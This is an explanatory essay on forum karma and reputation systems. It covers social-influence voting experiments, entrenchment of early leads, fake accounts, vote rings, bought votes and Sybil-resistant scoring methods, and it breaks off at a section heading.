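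*EigenKarma* replies that a forum could show everyone the ranking as seen from the founder's or moderators' position in the trust graph. Members would again share a common page, and a sudden crowd of newcomers couldn't quickly change it. In the example, starting from Ana would put Ben at the top for everyone, while starting from Dan would put Cleo there. The forum would therefore still have to choose collectively whose trust to start from.

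*Replacing the Karma Social Model with Whuffie*, an early proposal named after a fictional reputation score, would give each member an absolute score, which the site would use for its own functions, and a second score that each reader could weight to suit their own tastes. Readers who didn't want to set the weights themselves could choose from a few presets, such as "For The Explorer". The absolute score would preserve a common view alongside the personal ones, but the site would still need a fair way to calculate it.

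## Early leads and entrenched members

On a page that everyone shares, early votes influence later ones. A post with an early lead may gain more votes just because readers see it sooner and know that others liked it. Karma can help members in a similar way by making their posts start higher or their votes count for more, which can earn them more karma. Researchers have tested the advantage of early votes in randomised experiments, but most of the case against entrenched members rests on argument.

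### Songs in parallel worlds

A post with many early votes may get many later ones simply because it is good. Measuring how much the early votes mattered requires running the same contest several times. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, with 48 songs by unknown bands and 14,341 participants, most from a website popular with teenagers. One fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world.

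They ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people per world. In the first run, every participant saw the songs in a random order. In the second, participants in the eight worlds saw the most downloaded songs at the top.

In both runs, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the people who chose independently. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger in the second run. Songs the independent group liked best rarely did badly, and those it liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

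Sorting the list by downloads makes the counts more noticeable and moves popular songs to where people look first. Later researchers tried to separate the two effects. According to the review in *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021), Hogg and Lerman found position had about twice the effect of social influence, and one laboratory study found no social influence at all. A forum that hides its scores but still sorts by them may therefore remove only the smaller part of popular posts' advantage.

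In a follow-up music-market test with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts inverted the songs' apparent popularity. According to *Leading the Herd Astray*, the false popularity became real for most songs, but the inversion did not hold for the market as a whole.

### Random first votes

In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested how a single vote affects later votes on an unnamed news site. Over five months, they randomly gave each of 101,281 comments an upvote, a downvote or no vote. The next viewer was 32 percent more likely to upvote a comment that had been given an upvote than one given no vote, and the upvoted comments' final scores were 25 percent higher on average. A downvote attracted more downvotes, but also upvotes from readers who apparently wanted to correct it, and the two reactions cancelled out.

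The upvote seems to have changed readers' opinions of a comment. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports little sign that it merely attracted a different kind of voter. MIT News reports that the effect appeared in the politics, business, and culture and society categories, but not in economics, IT, general news or "fun". Duncan Watts, one of the researchers behind the song experiment, wondered whether people on this site were unusually inclined to be positive.

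The site listed comments by time, so votes could not move a comment up the page as they can on Reddit. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, cast random votes on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014 and subtracted their own votes from the final scores. An upvote raised a post's score by 11 percent on average and made it 24.6 percent more likely to reach 2,000 points. An upvote had no significant effect on a comment's score, but a downvote lowered it by 37 percent. Glenski and Weninger suspect that in large threads a single downvote could push a comment out of the 200 that Reddit displayed by default. A few very high scores dominate these averages, so the direction of each effect is more reliable than the percentage.

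In a newer experiment, early upvotes did not lead other people to add more. Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026), in *Good Question!*, gave one or two random upvotes to new questions on Stack Overflow in 2022 and analysed 22,856 questions, each by a different user. The votes brought a question more views and raised its chance of a new answer within four weeks from 56 to 65 percent. Oddly, the appendix shows that the treated questions finished only about 0.2 votes ahead of the others, although each had received at least one extra vote. If the main result is right, a likely reason is that hardly anyone voted. The net score of an untreated question rose by only 0.07 in four weeks.

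| Experiment | Items | Effect of a random upvote on the score | Effect of a random downvote on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues | Comments listed by time | +25% | None on average |
| Glenski and Weninger | Reddit posts | +11% | −5% |
| Glenski and Weninger | Reddit comments | Not significant | −37% |
| Wachs and colleagues | Stack Overflow questions | No further votes | Not tested |

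AI models may react to scores differently from people. *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked AI agents which of 114 economics papers they would read. When a paper started with five made-up selections attributed to earlier agents, 60 percent chose it, compared with 14 percent otherwise. In *Bias Cascade* (2026), simulated readers upvoted every comment whatever its starting score, although the model behind them had learned that a first upvote should attract more. A site that tests a ranking on simulated readers could therefore greatly overestimate the effect of early votes or miss it entirely.

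### Good links that nobody noticed

Eric Gilbert of Georgia Tech looked into a complaint from his students, who had posted links on Reddit without success, then seen the same links become popular when someone else posted them. Nieman Lab reports that he found 52 percent of popular links had already been posted by another user. Olson (2015), in *Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored*, notes that the study covered only r/pics, Reddit's community for pictures.

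Besides chance, the later post may have benefited from a better time of day or a wittier title, though Gilbert found that most new titles kept more than half of the original words. Reddit's general manager, Erik Martin, replied that a link catching on at the third attempt is not necessarily bad, since the site exists for readers and not for the people who submit links.

That is fair for links that eventually catch on, but Gilbert's 52 percent figure doesn't measure how many good links never do. If every posting of a good link has the same chance of success, and people always repost the link until it succeeds, a 48 percent chance would produce that figure and no good links would be lost. If people repost after only 80 percent of failures, the chance must be 35 percent to produce the same figure, and about 27 percent of good links never catch on.

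### When a lead becomes permanent

Laureti, Moret and Zhang, in *Aggregating partial, local evaluations to achieve global ranking*, model a site where popular items attract more evaluations. The chance that the next evaluation goes to item i is

pᵢ = vᵢ^α / Σⱼ vⱼ^α

Here vᵢ is the number of evaluations item i has had, counting from one, and α sets how strongly attention follows popularity. At α = 0, every item is equally likely to get the next evaluation. At α = 1 (linear preferential attachment), an item with twice as many evaluations as another is twice as likely to get the next one.

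Reputations are reliable below the value 1 and biased above it. Below 1, every item keeps collecting evaluations, and their average approaches the item's true quality. Above 1, some items never get evaluated, so the ranking stays wrong however long the site runs.

Two equally good comments end up with equal attention below the boundary of 1, while above it one of them eventually gets all the new attention. At exactly 1, every division of attention is equally likely in the long run, so there is a 20 percent chance that one comment ends up with at least 90 percent of it.

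Attention can be very unequal even when items are ranked in the right order. Below the boundary, if better items also attract more evaluations at the start, an item's share of attention is proportional to its quality raised to the power 1/(1 − α). An item twice as good as another gets four times the attention at α = 0.5 and 32 times at α = 0.8.

The model optimistically assumes that evaluations are accurate on average, regardless of how popular an item already is. The random upvotes on the news site changed people's evaluations, and more votes won't remove that bias. A forum post also has only hours or days to recover from a bad start, whereas in the model it has unlimited time.

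### How karma earns more karma

For members, the process begins with a privilege such as a higher starting score for their posts. More people then see and upvote the member's next post, which raises the member's karma again. Heavier votes help the member less directly, by raising posts from people the member favours, who then gain voting power and may use it to upvote the member in return.

The same formula can describe this if karma takes the place of evaluations. Suppose two members write equally well and equally often, but one starts with 400 karma and the other with 100. They divide all new karma in proportion to their existing karma raised to the power α. If it arrives in small amounts, the older member's share of their combined total develops as follows:

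| α | At the start (500 points) | At 5,000 points | At 50,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 53% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 60% | 53% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 97% | 99.7% |

Below 1, the old lead gradually stops mattering. At 2, the newer member never gets past 133 points.

LessWrong's vote weights are far below the boundary at which an early lead becomes permanent. A strong vote rises from 5 points at 500 karma to 16 at 500,000, so vote weight grows as roughly the 0.17 power of karma. For the lead to become permanent, the karma that members earn would have to rise with roughly the sixth power of their vote weight. But the fading of old leads helps only newcomers who keep posting, and someone whose first ten posts rank low may give up long before then.

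### What has been measured

The best figures on head starts come from Slashdot, where Lampe and Resnick estimated that each extra starting point was associated with 1.08 extra points in the final score, after allowing for karma, length and time of posting. One of those points is the starting point itself, so only the other 0.08 could come from additional votes, and only votes add karma. At that rate, a one-point head start would bring a member about eight net upvotes per hundred comments.

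The estimate has weaknesses. Karma and starting score were so closely correlated (0.91) that the analysis could hardly separate their effects. Scores were also capped at 5 points, so some comments that started high could not gain more.

A head start can greatly affect what people read, even if it brings little karma. About 16 percent of comments that started at a score of 2 reached at least 4, the default threshold for replies, compared with 7 percent of those that started at 1. Adding one point to the final scores of the comments that started at 1 would have raised their share to 11 percent. The extra point therefore accounts for about half the gap, and better writing or more attention accounts for the rest.

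TurnKey Linux's *An experiment* describes how one user raised a Slashdot account's karma from neutral to "excellent", the top level, in 48 hours. The author revived an unused account from 1998, paid for early notice of stories, and posted seven short comments as soon as the stories opened. Six reached a score of 5 and one reached 4. The author credits posting early and having an old account number, but tried both together, with no comparison, so either might have been enough. Still, karma could not have been much of a barrier on Slashdot if someone without any could gain it so quickly.

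Upvotes can also entrench members by encouraging them to stay. In the Stack Overflow experiment, random upvotes raised the share of users who asked another question within four weeks from 27.1 to 28.8 percent, and the share who answered someone else's from 16.3 to 18.4 percent. A single upvote raised the median user's reputation by 67 percent. Users who gained enough reputation from it to vote did not respond more strongly than others, so the new privilege probably did not cause the increase in activity.

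About a third of the intended sample dropped out, mostly because people deleted their questions. Under the worst assumptions about the missing participants, the combined effects of one or two upvotes on asking and on answering could each be slightly negative, though the effects of a single upvote remain positive. Wachs and colleagues also recorded only whether people posted again. To test whether having karma leads to more karma, researchers would have to give randomly chosen members extra karma and compare how readers receive their later posts.

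### Complaints about groupthink and inflation

The complaints on the EA Forum go further than this evidence supports. One member, whose strong vote was worth 5 points after fewer than a dozen posts, thought such weights let a fairly small group decide what everyone sees. The member argued that the most active users are probably also the most committed and most likely to share the movement's beliefs, so giving their votes more weight amplifies existing agreement. This is plausible, but the member did not compare the actual ranking with one in which all votes counted equally.

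Others objected that posts about the community itself stay on the front page and collect karma because everyone has an opinion on them, while demanding technical posts drop off before many people have seen them. Another member answered that high karma is a good sign of quality, but low karma is weak evidence either way. That resembles the song experiment, in which the worst songs rarely did well but good ones could fail. This pattern is an argument for giving neglected posts a second chance and leaving the successful ones alone.

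Members also complain of karma inflation, meaning that a post today earns more points than an equally good one did years ago. Growth in readership causes some of this, but heavier votes can also cause it, even if nobody new joins. On LessWrong's scale, ordinary upvotes from ten members with less than 1,000 karma add 10 points, and the same ten people add 20 once they have all passed 1,000. The member who raised the problem conceded that the forum's growth made it hard to say how much the vote weights contributed.

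Karma inflation hardly affects the order of posts written in the same week, but it distorts lists of the best posts of all time and makes any fixed karma requirement easier to reach. If vote weight were proportional to karma, total karma would grow exponentially, because each increase would make the next one larger. With logarithmic weights, total karma grows only slightly faster than linearly.

### Remedies and their costs

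A site can hide a comment's score for the first few hours so that early votes don't sway later voters. Lampe and Resnick point out that this helps only if people copy earlier ratings. If voters overlook a comment because it is far down the page, the site has to direct attention to it instead. Threshold filters also don't work while scores are hidden, and on a fast site that period may cover most of the conversation.

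In the online course experiment by Celis and colleagues, showing vote totals seemed to make little difference to quality. Outside professors gave similar grades to the explanations chosen with visible and with hidden totals, even though reported learning differed. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, simulated 100 AI agents deciding what to accept into a shared knowledge base. Keeping votes secret until everyone had voted raised precision, the share of accepted items that deserved it, by more than 8 percentage points. No other single feature helped as much. The size of the gain depends on how readily the simulated voters copy each other. A forum using this method would have to close voting before revealing the votes.

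Random exposure gives every new post some readers regardless of its score. Laureti and colleagues calculate that, with N posts and readers assigned at random, about N × log(N/λ) evaluations leave λ posts unseen. For 1,000 posts, about 2,300 evaluations leave 100 unseen, and about 6,900 leave one. Software that always offered the least-read post next would need only 1,000 to cover them all. Random exposure also shows readers more dull posts. Glenski and Weninger cite an experiment in which random order produced the least biased ratings but risked boring people. Reserving one place in ten for new posts would be a reasonable compromise.

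Logarithmic vote weights keep α low, so old leads fade. But they do little to limit the influence of a large group of established members who vote alike, and much of the gain in weight comes early. On LessWrong, a member's strong vote grows from 1 point to 5 over the first 500 karma, a bigger proportional increase than over the next 499,500.

A cap on karma or vote weight lets newer members catch up completely, because those at the top stop gaining. But a capped score can't show whether a contributor is good or outstanding. Johnson sets a minimum weight as well as a maximum, so that newcomers always have some influence.

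Decay makes old karma expire. If a member earns nothing new, karma K₀ shrinks over time t to

K(t) = K₀ × e^(−δt)

where δ is the rate of decay. Half is gone after 0.69/δ, which is about seven months if δ is 0.1 per month. Decay also limits inflation, since a member who keeps earning at the same rate eventually loses as much as they gain. But it penalises people who write rarely and well, or who take a year off to look after a baby.

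Johnson avoids part of that penalty by keeping separate counts of good and bad outcomes and reducing both at the same rate. A member with 90 good outcomes and 10 bad ones has a reputation of 0.90. If a long absence halves the counts to 45 and 5, the reputation stays at 0.90 but becomes easier to change. Ten more bad outcomes would then lower it to 0.75, compared with 0.82 if the counts had not been reduced.

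Combined with a fixed threshold, decay can even create the entrenchment it is meant to prevent. Suppose a tenth of everyone's karma expires each month, and members earn 20 points a month, or 30 once they have at least 250 karma and their posts get a head start:

- below 250: next month's karma = 0.9 × karma + 20
- at 250 or above: next month's karma = 0.9 × karma + 30

A newcomer's karma levels off at 200 and never reaches the threshold of 250. An equally good member who already has 260 rises to 300 and stays there. With a threshold of 150, both would end at 300, and with a threshold of 350, both at 200. Without decay, the newcomer would pass 250 in the thirteenth month. A site that introduces decay therefore has to lower its thresholds to a level a good new member can still reach.

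## Fake accounts, vote rings and bought votes

Some remedies for entrenchment, such as a minimum vote weight for newcomers, give every new account some influence, so a person can gain more influence by opening more accounts. In the earlier example of sixty members against forty, a member of the smaller group who opens 21 extra accounts can give that side 61 votes and all ten places on the page.

One vote per account therefore means one vote per person only if accounts are hard to get. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, cites the computer scientist John Douceur's result that a network can't prevent Sybil attacks unless a central authority vouches for people's identities, except under unrealistic assumptions about resources and coordination. Most forums could check identities but choose not to, because checks put people off and many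 members want to write under a pseudonym.

### How attackers add votes

In a vote ring, several people agree to upvote each other's posts. If ten members do this, each of their posts gets nine upvotes. With no downvotes, each post has a Wilson lower bound of 0.70 and ranks above comment A in the earlier table, which scored 0.60 with nine upvotes and one downvote.

Checking identities doesn't stop a vote ring, since every account in it may belong to a different person. Friends who enjoy each other's writing produce much the same voting pattern as a ring, so a site has to decide how much mutual voting to allow.

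People can buy votes instead of recruiting friends or creating extra accounts. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) found a seller offering Reddit upvotes for $0.02 each. It estimates that about 40 cents' worth would lift a planted post's score into the range of posts that chatbots quote. Buyers can also get old accounts, so a karma requirement makes an attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

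Bought votes may not last, but at the advertised price, 20 surviving upvotes would cost only $4 even if Reddit cancelled nine out of ten. A few early votes can also make a large difference. Under Reddit's old "hot" formula, going from 1 net upvote to 20 helped a post as much as being 16 hours newer.

### Why a symmetric score can't be Sybil-proof

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that a large class of reputation functions can't discount votes from fake accounts. A reputation function takes a graph of who has endorsed whom and gives each account a score.

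A reputation function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links between accounts, not on who the accounts are. Swapping two accounts' places in the graph then swaps their scores and changes nothing else. Ordinary karma is symmetric. Karma that gives high-karma members heavier votes is also symmetric, as long as everyone's karma comes from the same votes under the same rules.

In *Network Economics*, Loiseau (2016) assumes that an attacker can create accounts, link them to each other in any way, and divide among them the endorsements the attacker has received from others. A scoring function is Sybil-proof for rankings if these moves never let an attacker catch up with someone who was ahead. The theorem excludes functions that always give everyone the same score, which are Sybil-proof but useless.

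In the proof, the attacker copies the whole graph. Suppose Paul and Mal have both endorsed Rosa, and nobody has endorsed Paul or Mal. Rosa ranks above Mal. Mal now opens three accounts and has two of them endorse the third, which produces a second graph identical to the first. A symmetric function must therefore give the copy of Rosa the same score as Rosa, and Mal controls that copy.

This table shows the scores after the attack. The PageRank scores come from a simple version in which every account starts with 0.15 and passes 85 percent of its score to the accounts it endorses.

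| Account | Endorsed by | Endorsements | PageRank | Trust starting from Paul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | Paul, Mal | 2 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Paul | Nobody | 0 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Mal | Nobody | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Copy of Rosa | Copies of Paul and Mal | 2 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Copy of Paul | Nobody | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Copy of Mal | Nobody | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |

Copying everything works against any symmetric function, but attackers often have easier options. Under PageRank, Mal could stop endorsing Rosa and have all three new accounts endorse Mal's original account. Mal's score would rise to 0.53, and Rosa's would fall to 0.28. Werthenbach and Pouwelse call this use of new accounts link farming in *Survey on social reputation mechanisms* (2022). Loiseau also gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric function is safe even if the attacker can add only one account.

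The theorem applies to scores that depend on links alone. A site also has records of when each account voted, from which IP address and on what kind of device, and an attacker can't copy all of that as easily as links. These records can expose fake accounts, but the site's security then depends on how well it investigates accounts rather than on its scoring formula.

### Trust from chosen accounts

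The last column of the table shows a way to avoid this problem. All trust starts with Paul, and each account passes on 85 percent of what it receives. Rosa gets 0.85, while the copies get nothing, because no path of endorsements leads from Paul to any of them. The function isn't symmetric, since swapping Paul with his copy would change the scores. Mal can copy Paul's links but can't make the copy a starting account.

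In EigenTrust, a method designed for file-sharing networks, each participant rates the others. The software scales each participant's ratings to add up to one, then repeatedly passes trust along those ratings until the scores stop changing. A set of participants trusted in advance keeps groups of malicious accounts from generating trust among themselves.

Fake accounts can still multiply trust that the attacker already has. Suppose genuine members pass Mal an amount of trust x. If Mal endorses a fake account that endorses only Mal, trust circulates between the two accounts and Mal's score rises to x/(1 − 0.85²), or about 3.6x. EigenTrust is therefore not Sybil-proof. But Mal's accounts together can never hold more than x/0.15, or about 6.7x, however many there are. Mal can exceed that limit only by persuading more genuine members to endorse them.

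Advogato, the free-software site whose rating method appeared earlier, used a stricter calculation to decide which accounts to accept as members. It treated trust as a fluid flowing from a few starting accounts through pipes of limited size. Accepting an account used up one unit of trust, and only the remainder could flow to the people that account had certified. Accounts closer to the starting accounts had larger capacities.

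Suppose a member with a capacity of five units mistakenly certifies Mal. Accepting that member uses one unit, so at most four of Mal's accounts can get in, however many Mal creates. If Mal fools three such members, the limit is twelve. The damage depends on how many genuine members make mistakes and how close they are to the starting accounts.

A site can also score each person by the flow that reaches them. Loiseau explains that an attacker can't raise their own score with fake accounts under this method, but may still rise in the ranking by lowering other people's scores. Suppose the starting account sends two units to Mal and one to Ines, and both pass everything on to Wen. Wen scores 3 and Mal scores 2. If Mal stops endorsing Wen, Wen's score falls to 1 and Mal moves ahead.

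PathRank prevents this too, by counting only the best single path of endorsements from the start to each person. Mal can affect Wen's score only if Wen's best path runs through Mal, and in that case Wen already ranks below Mal. So Mal can't pull down anyone who ranks higher. However, this method discards a lot of information, because further endorsements make no difference unless they provide a better path.

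All these methods rely on a difference between genuine members and fake accounts. Defences based on social networks assume that creating identities is easy but getting real people to link to them is hard, as Yu explains in *Distributed Computing Column 43*. Prost cites research showing that these defences fail when attackers target the edges of a network. They probably work less well for upvotes than for certificates of trust, because few people would vouch for a stranger but many will upvote a stranger's joke. An attacker can also copy jokes that have already done well.

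The community also has to choose the starting accounts. Even good members score low or not at all if the chosen people have never heard of them, and whoever makes the choice gains lasting influence over what everyone reads. EigenKarma's personal scores avoid this choice but give up a shared ranking. Prost proposes using five sets of starting accounts, replacing a fifth of the members each year and filling a fifth of the seats at random. This makes capture harder, though Prost concedes that the sets could still drift towards the preferences of dominant groups.

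### Voting rules that ignore extra accounts

A site that doesn't want to pick trusted members could look for a false-name-proof voting rule, under which nobody can gain by voting more than once under different names. Such rules exist, but a short argument shows why hardly anyone would want to use them.

Suppose members vote to show or hide a comment, and the rule that decides the outcome treats all accounts alike but may involve chance. Let P(a, b) be the probability of showing the comment when a accounts vote to show it and b vote to hide it.

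- Someone who has already voted to show the comment must not gain by adding a second vote. So when a is at least 1, P(a + 1, b) can't be higher than P(a, b).
- A genuine member who wants to show the comment must not do better by staying away. So P(a + 1, b) can't be lower than P(a, b) either.

Once one account has voted to show the comment, further votes to show it therefore change nothing, and the same is true of votes to hide it. The result can depend only on whether each side has at least one voter. If the rule also treats showing and hiding alike, any comment with votes on both sides must have a 50% chance of being shown, whether the votes are 99 to 1 in favour or the reverse.

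A site could avoid the coin toss by favouring one side, for instance by hiding any comment that receives even one downvote. Extra downvotes would then have no effect, but one hostile member could hide every comment.

With more options, the rules become even less responsive. In 2008 the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer described all the false-name-proof rules that use ranked ballots, treat all voters equally and all options equally, and never leave people worse off for voting. The most responsive of them picks two options at random. If all voters prefer the same one, it wins, and otherwise a coin toss decides. If ten comments compete for the top place, the one everybody considers best has only a 20 percent chance of getting it, because it has to be one of the two drawn.

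These results assume that extra accounts are free and unlimited. If accounts cost money, a site can let the number of votes have a small effect on the outcome. For example, if an account costs 10 cents and each extra vote raises the chance of success by one percentage point, buying votes is worthwhile only for someone who values success at more than $10. Attackers get much more for their money under ordinary upvoting, where a few votes can move a post up a whole page.

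### Votes weighted by money

Fake accounts are a much easier problem to solve when participants pay for their influence, as they do in auctions. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidding under a second name can only raise the bidder's own price. *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms* (Pan, Mazorra and colleagues, 2024) proves that, among mechanisms that allocate something to bidders with private valuations, a second-price auction with fair tie-breaking is the only one that resists fake identities while also wasting nothing, treating bidders alike and making honest bids optimal.

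Steemit, the blockchain-based site that pays users for popular posts, brought money into forum voting. A vote there counts for more if the voter has a larger stake in the site's currency, Steem. If weight is proportional to stake, opening more accounts achieves nothing, because the same tokens have the same total weight however their owner divides them. Other formulas lack this property:

| Weight of a vote | 1,000 tokens in one account | The same tokens in 100 accounts |
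|---|---|---|
| Square root of tokens | 32 | 316 |
| Proportional to tokens | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Square of tokens | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

Making a vote's weight grow more slowly than the voter's stake limits the power of the rich, but it rewards people for splitting their holdings across several accounts. Weighting votes by the square of the stake gives the rich more power and rewards people for pooling their holdings.

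LessWrong's vote weights have the same weakness as the square root, because they grow much more slowly than karma. A member with 1,000 karma has a strong vote of 6 points, while someone who earned the same total through ten accounts with 100 karma each has ten strong votes of 3 points, or 30 in all. The scale does limit the influence of brand-new accounts, as a participant in the EA Forum debate said, but it favours a patient attacker with several established ones. The attacker still has to earn karma separately in each account, because it can't be transferred.

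Steemit weights votes by the number of tokens a member holds, which solves the problem of fake accounts because the system no longer tries to count people. But members can buy tokens, and with them influence. If 100 members hold ten tokens each, a buyer with 1,001 can outvote all of them together. The buyer can sell the tokens later and loses money only if their price has fallen. Someone with a large stake can also upvote their own posts and collect part of the rewards.

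Weighting votes by tokens also doesn't keep out bots. Prost cites an analysis of four years of Steemit data that found a significant number of bot accounts downvoting content. Some of these bots may have been fighting spam or plagiarism, so their downvotes weren't necessarily unfair. But a bot has as much voting power as a person with the same number of tokens, and it can vote on far more posts than anyone could read.

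### Reddit and Digg in 2026

Large forums mostly rely on finding fake votes and cancelling them. On June 16, 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, wrote that the company was revoking nearly two million inauthentic votes every day. Reddit had announced in the spring that it was removing 100,000 automated accounts a day, according to PPC Land (2026). The site reported 121 million daily users for the end of 2025, so it was cancelling about one vote a day for every 60 users.

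Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026) reports that Reddit uses large language models to look for suspicious activity, including subtle patterns of coordinated behaviour, from the moment someone creates an account. Reddit also makes accounts that look automated prove that a human is behind them. Novaknown points out that Reddit asks for this proof only when it already suspects an account, so an account that behaves plausibly never has to give it.

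These figures don't measure how well the defence works. Reddit hasn't said how many fake votes it misses or how many genuine ones it cancels by mistake, and a rise in cancellations could mean either better detection or more cheating. Some cheats also seem to go unnoticed. PPC Land reports that after Reddit let users hide their posting history in 2025, volunteer moderators saw bot farms use the feature to conceal their activity. The moderators, who often know their community best, can't see hidden histories, though Reddit's automated systems can still check them.

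Cancelling a vote also may not undo its effect. Glenski and Weninger's random upvotes on Reddit posts attracted further votes, so a bought vote that Reddit cancels after a few hours may already have attracted genuine ones. Detecting bought votes quickly is therefore as important as detecting them accurately, particularly in a post's first hour.

Digg had less success. Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, wrote in the letter announcing the closure of the 2026 beta that spammers had arrived almost immediately. In passages quoted by 9to5Mac, he says the spammers had noticed that Google still gave weight to links from Digg. A spammer could therefore profit from a post even if no Digg member read it. Mezzell called bots a problem for the whole internet, but thought they had hit Digg harder "because trust is the product".

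Bots may not have been the only reason Digg's relaunch failed. Mezzell also wrote that the company had failed to find a product people wanted enough, and TechSpot lists competition from established sites as another difficulty. A summary in Slashdot's *Digg Relaunch Fails* (2026) mentions both the struggle to attract users and the flood of bots. The two problems probably made each other worse. Fifty fake votes may hardly matter in a busy Reddit thread but can decide the front page of a site with few members, and people are unlikely to join a site whose front page is full of spam. Digg planned another attempt.

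### Taking the lowest of several signals

A site that collects several kinds of evidence about an account has to combine them. Prost, a computer scientist at the French research institute Inria, argues against averaging. Suppose an account scores 0.7 for the number of endorsements it has received and 0.5 for how trustworthy the endorsers are. Its owner adds fake endorsements, which raise the first score to 1.0 but lower the second to 0.3. The average rises from 0.60 to 0.65, so the attack works. If the site uses the lower of the two scores instead, the account's overall score falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

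Taking the minimum of several signals works only if the tricks that raise one signal lower another or cost too much. On X, for example, people compare the likes on a reply with the likes on the original post, but anyone who can fake likes can skew the comparison. Prost proves that, in a simplified linear model, either some combination of tricks raises every signal by more than it costs, and taking the minimum doesn't help, or the attacker's net gain is at most the gap between their strongest and weakest signals before the attack.

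Using the minimum also gives attackers less feedback. An average rises when an attacker works out how to manipulate one signal, so they can see that it worked and start on the next. An attacker whose signals are all about equal has to manipulate every one of them before the minimum rises.

Prost tested the idea on simulated researchers in MagMell, a proposed but unbuilt publishing network. This table shows how many percentage points in rank each attack moved a newcomer with one strong paper. The geometric mean multiplies the signals and takes a root, so it penalises low signals more than an ordinary average does.

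| Attack | Recognition by others only | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 endorsements from fake accounts | +16 | +15 | −26 | −60 |
| 400 endorsements from fake accounts | +39 | +42 | −16 | −62 |
| 400 endorsements from a ring | +39 | −11 | −43 | −62 |
| 5 computer-generated papers | +3 | −10 | −22 | +3 |
| 50 computer-generated papers | +18 | −2 | −33 | −61 |

With the minimum, all but very small attacks backfired. The attacker also always lost with the geometric mean, but the penalty for fake endorsements shrank as their number grew.

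Scoring accounts by their lowest signal ranked honest accounts less accurately than averaging the signals. The correlation between an account's score and its true quality was 0.51 for the minimum, 0.57 for the geometric mean and 0.62 for the average. When recognition by others was only a weak sign of quality, the correlation fell to 0.31 for the minimum and 0.49 for the average. Errors in different signals partly cancel out in an average, while the minimum uses only the lowest signal.

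The signals meant to catch cheats also lowered the rank of about 7 percent of honest accounts, by a median of 37 percentage points. In a more varied population, people with unusual but legitimate habits, such as reading fast or writing mainly for their own field, were 2.7 times as likely as others to lose enough rank to trigger a human review.

If a site flags the 2 percent of accounts with the most mutual voting, a ring that makes up 10 percent of the membership will mostly escape, because so many accounts vote this way that it looks normal. Prost therefore adds fixed limits, such as a maximum share of endorsements that a member may return. These limits catch rings of any size, but they also catch honest members of small groups who read and cite one another.

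The geometric mean ranked honest accounts more accurately than the minimum and also made every tested attack unprofitable, so Prost doesn't conclude that the minimum is the best rule. A fairer comparison would let attackers search for the best mix of tricks against each rule, and would include attempts to lower other people's rank, which these simulations didn't measure. Members can't choose who endorses them, so if 20 fake endorsements lower a newcomer's rank by 60 points, a rival could buy 20 for the newcomer.

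## Karma requirements and newcomers

A community can restrict all new accounts, instead of trying to detect fake ones, by requiring a minimum karma or account age. This stops a banned spammer from returning immediately under another name, but it also shuts out honest newcomers.

### Why cheap names make newcomers suspect

Friedman and Resnick (2001) argue in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that communities have good reason to distrust newcomers if anyone can escape a bad reputation by taking a new name. They cite a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the group found out, she moved on to other groups. In another case, someone claiming to be 15 spent months deceiving a group for parents of premature babies. The group then began checking that its members were parents, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

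Their model is a repeated game. In each round, members meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. The table shows how many points a member gets.

| | The other member cooperates | The other member cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Member cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Member cheats | 2 | 0 |

Everyone can look up what each name has done before. Suppose a tenth of the members leave after each round and the same number of newcomers replace them, so people stay for ten rounds on average.

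If nobody can change names, members can cooperate with everyone except those who cheated in the previous round. A cheater gains 1 point now and loses 2 points in the next round. The cheater has a 90 percent chance of still being there, so the expected loss is 1.8 points, which is more than the gain. But if members can change names freely, the cheater returns as a newcomer, the others cooperate again, and cheating gains 1 point every time.

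A drastic rule could still prevent this. If everybody cheated forever after a single offence, nobody would want to commit the first one. But in a large group somebody will soon commit one by accident or for fun, and under this rule all cooperation would then end.

Friedman and Resnick's more practical answer is to require dues from newcomers. When a newcomer meets an established member, the newcomer cooperates and the established member sometimes cheats. A cheat who takes a new name has to go through this again. In rounds when established members demand dues, the returning cheat loses 2 points if paired with an established member and 1 point if paired with another newcomer, or 1.9 on average. The expected loss is 1.71 points after allowing for the chance that the cheat has left by then. To cancel the 1 point gained by cheating, established members must demand dues in about 58 percent of rounds.

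An honest newcomer therefore loses about 1.05 points on arrival. A member who stays for an average time gets half of this back by collecting dues from later newcomers, so the net loss is about 0.53 out of a possible 10 points. Someone who leaves after the first round gets nothing back.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement does substantially better in a large group where a few people make mistakes or like causing trouble. Established members must be better off than newcomers, or people would gain by cheating and then returning as newcomers. The least wasteful way to create this gap is to let established members take something from newcomers. Restricting newcomers to low stakes wastes more, because nobody receives what they lose. A karma requirement is closer to such a restriction, since nobody benefits when it blocks a good post.

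### Free names that can't be replaced

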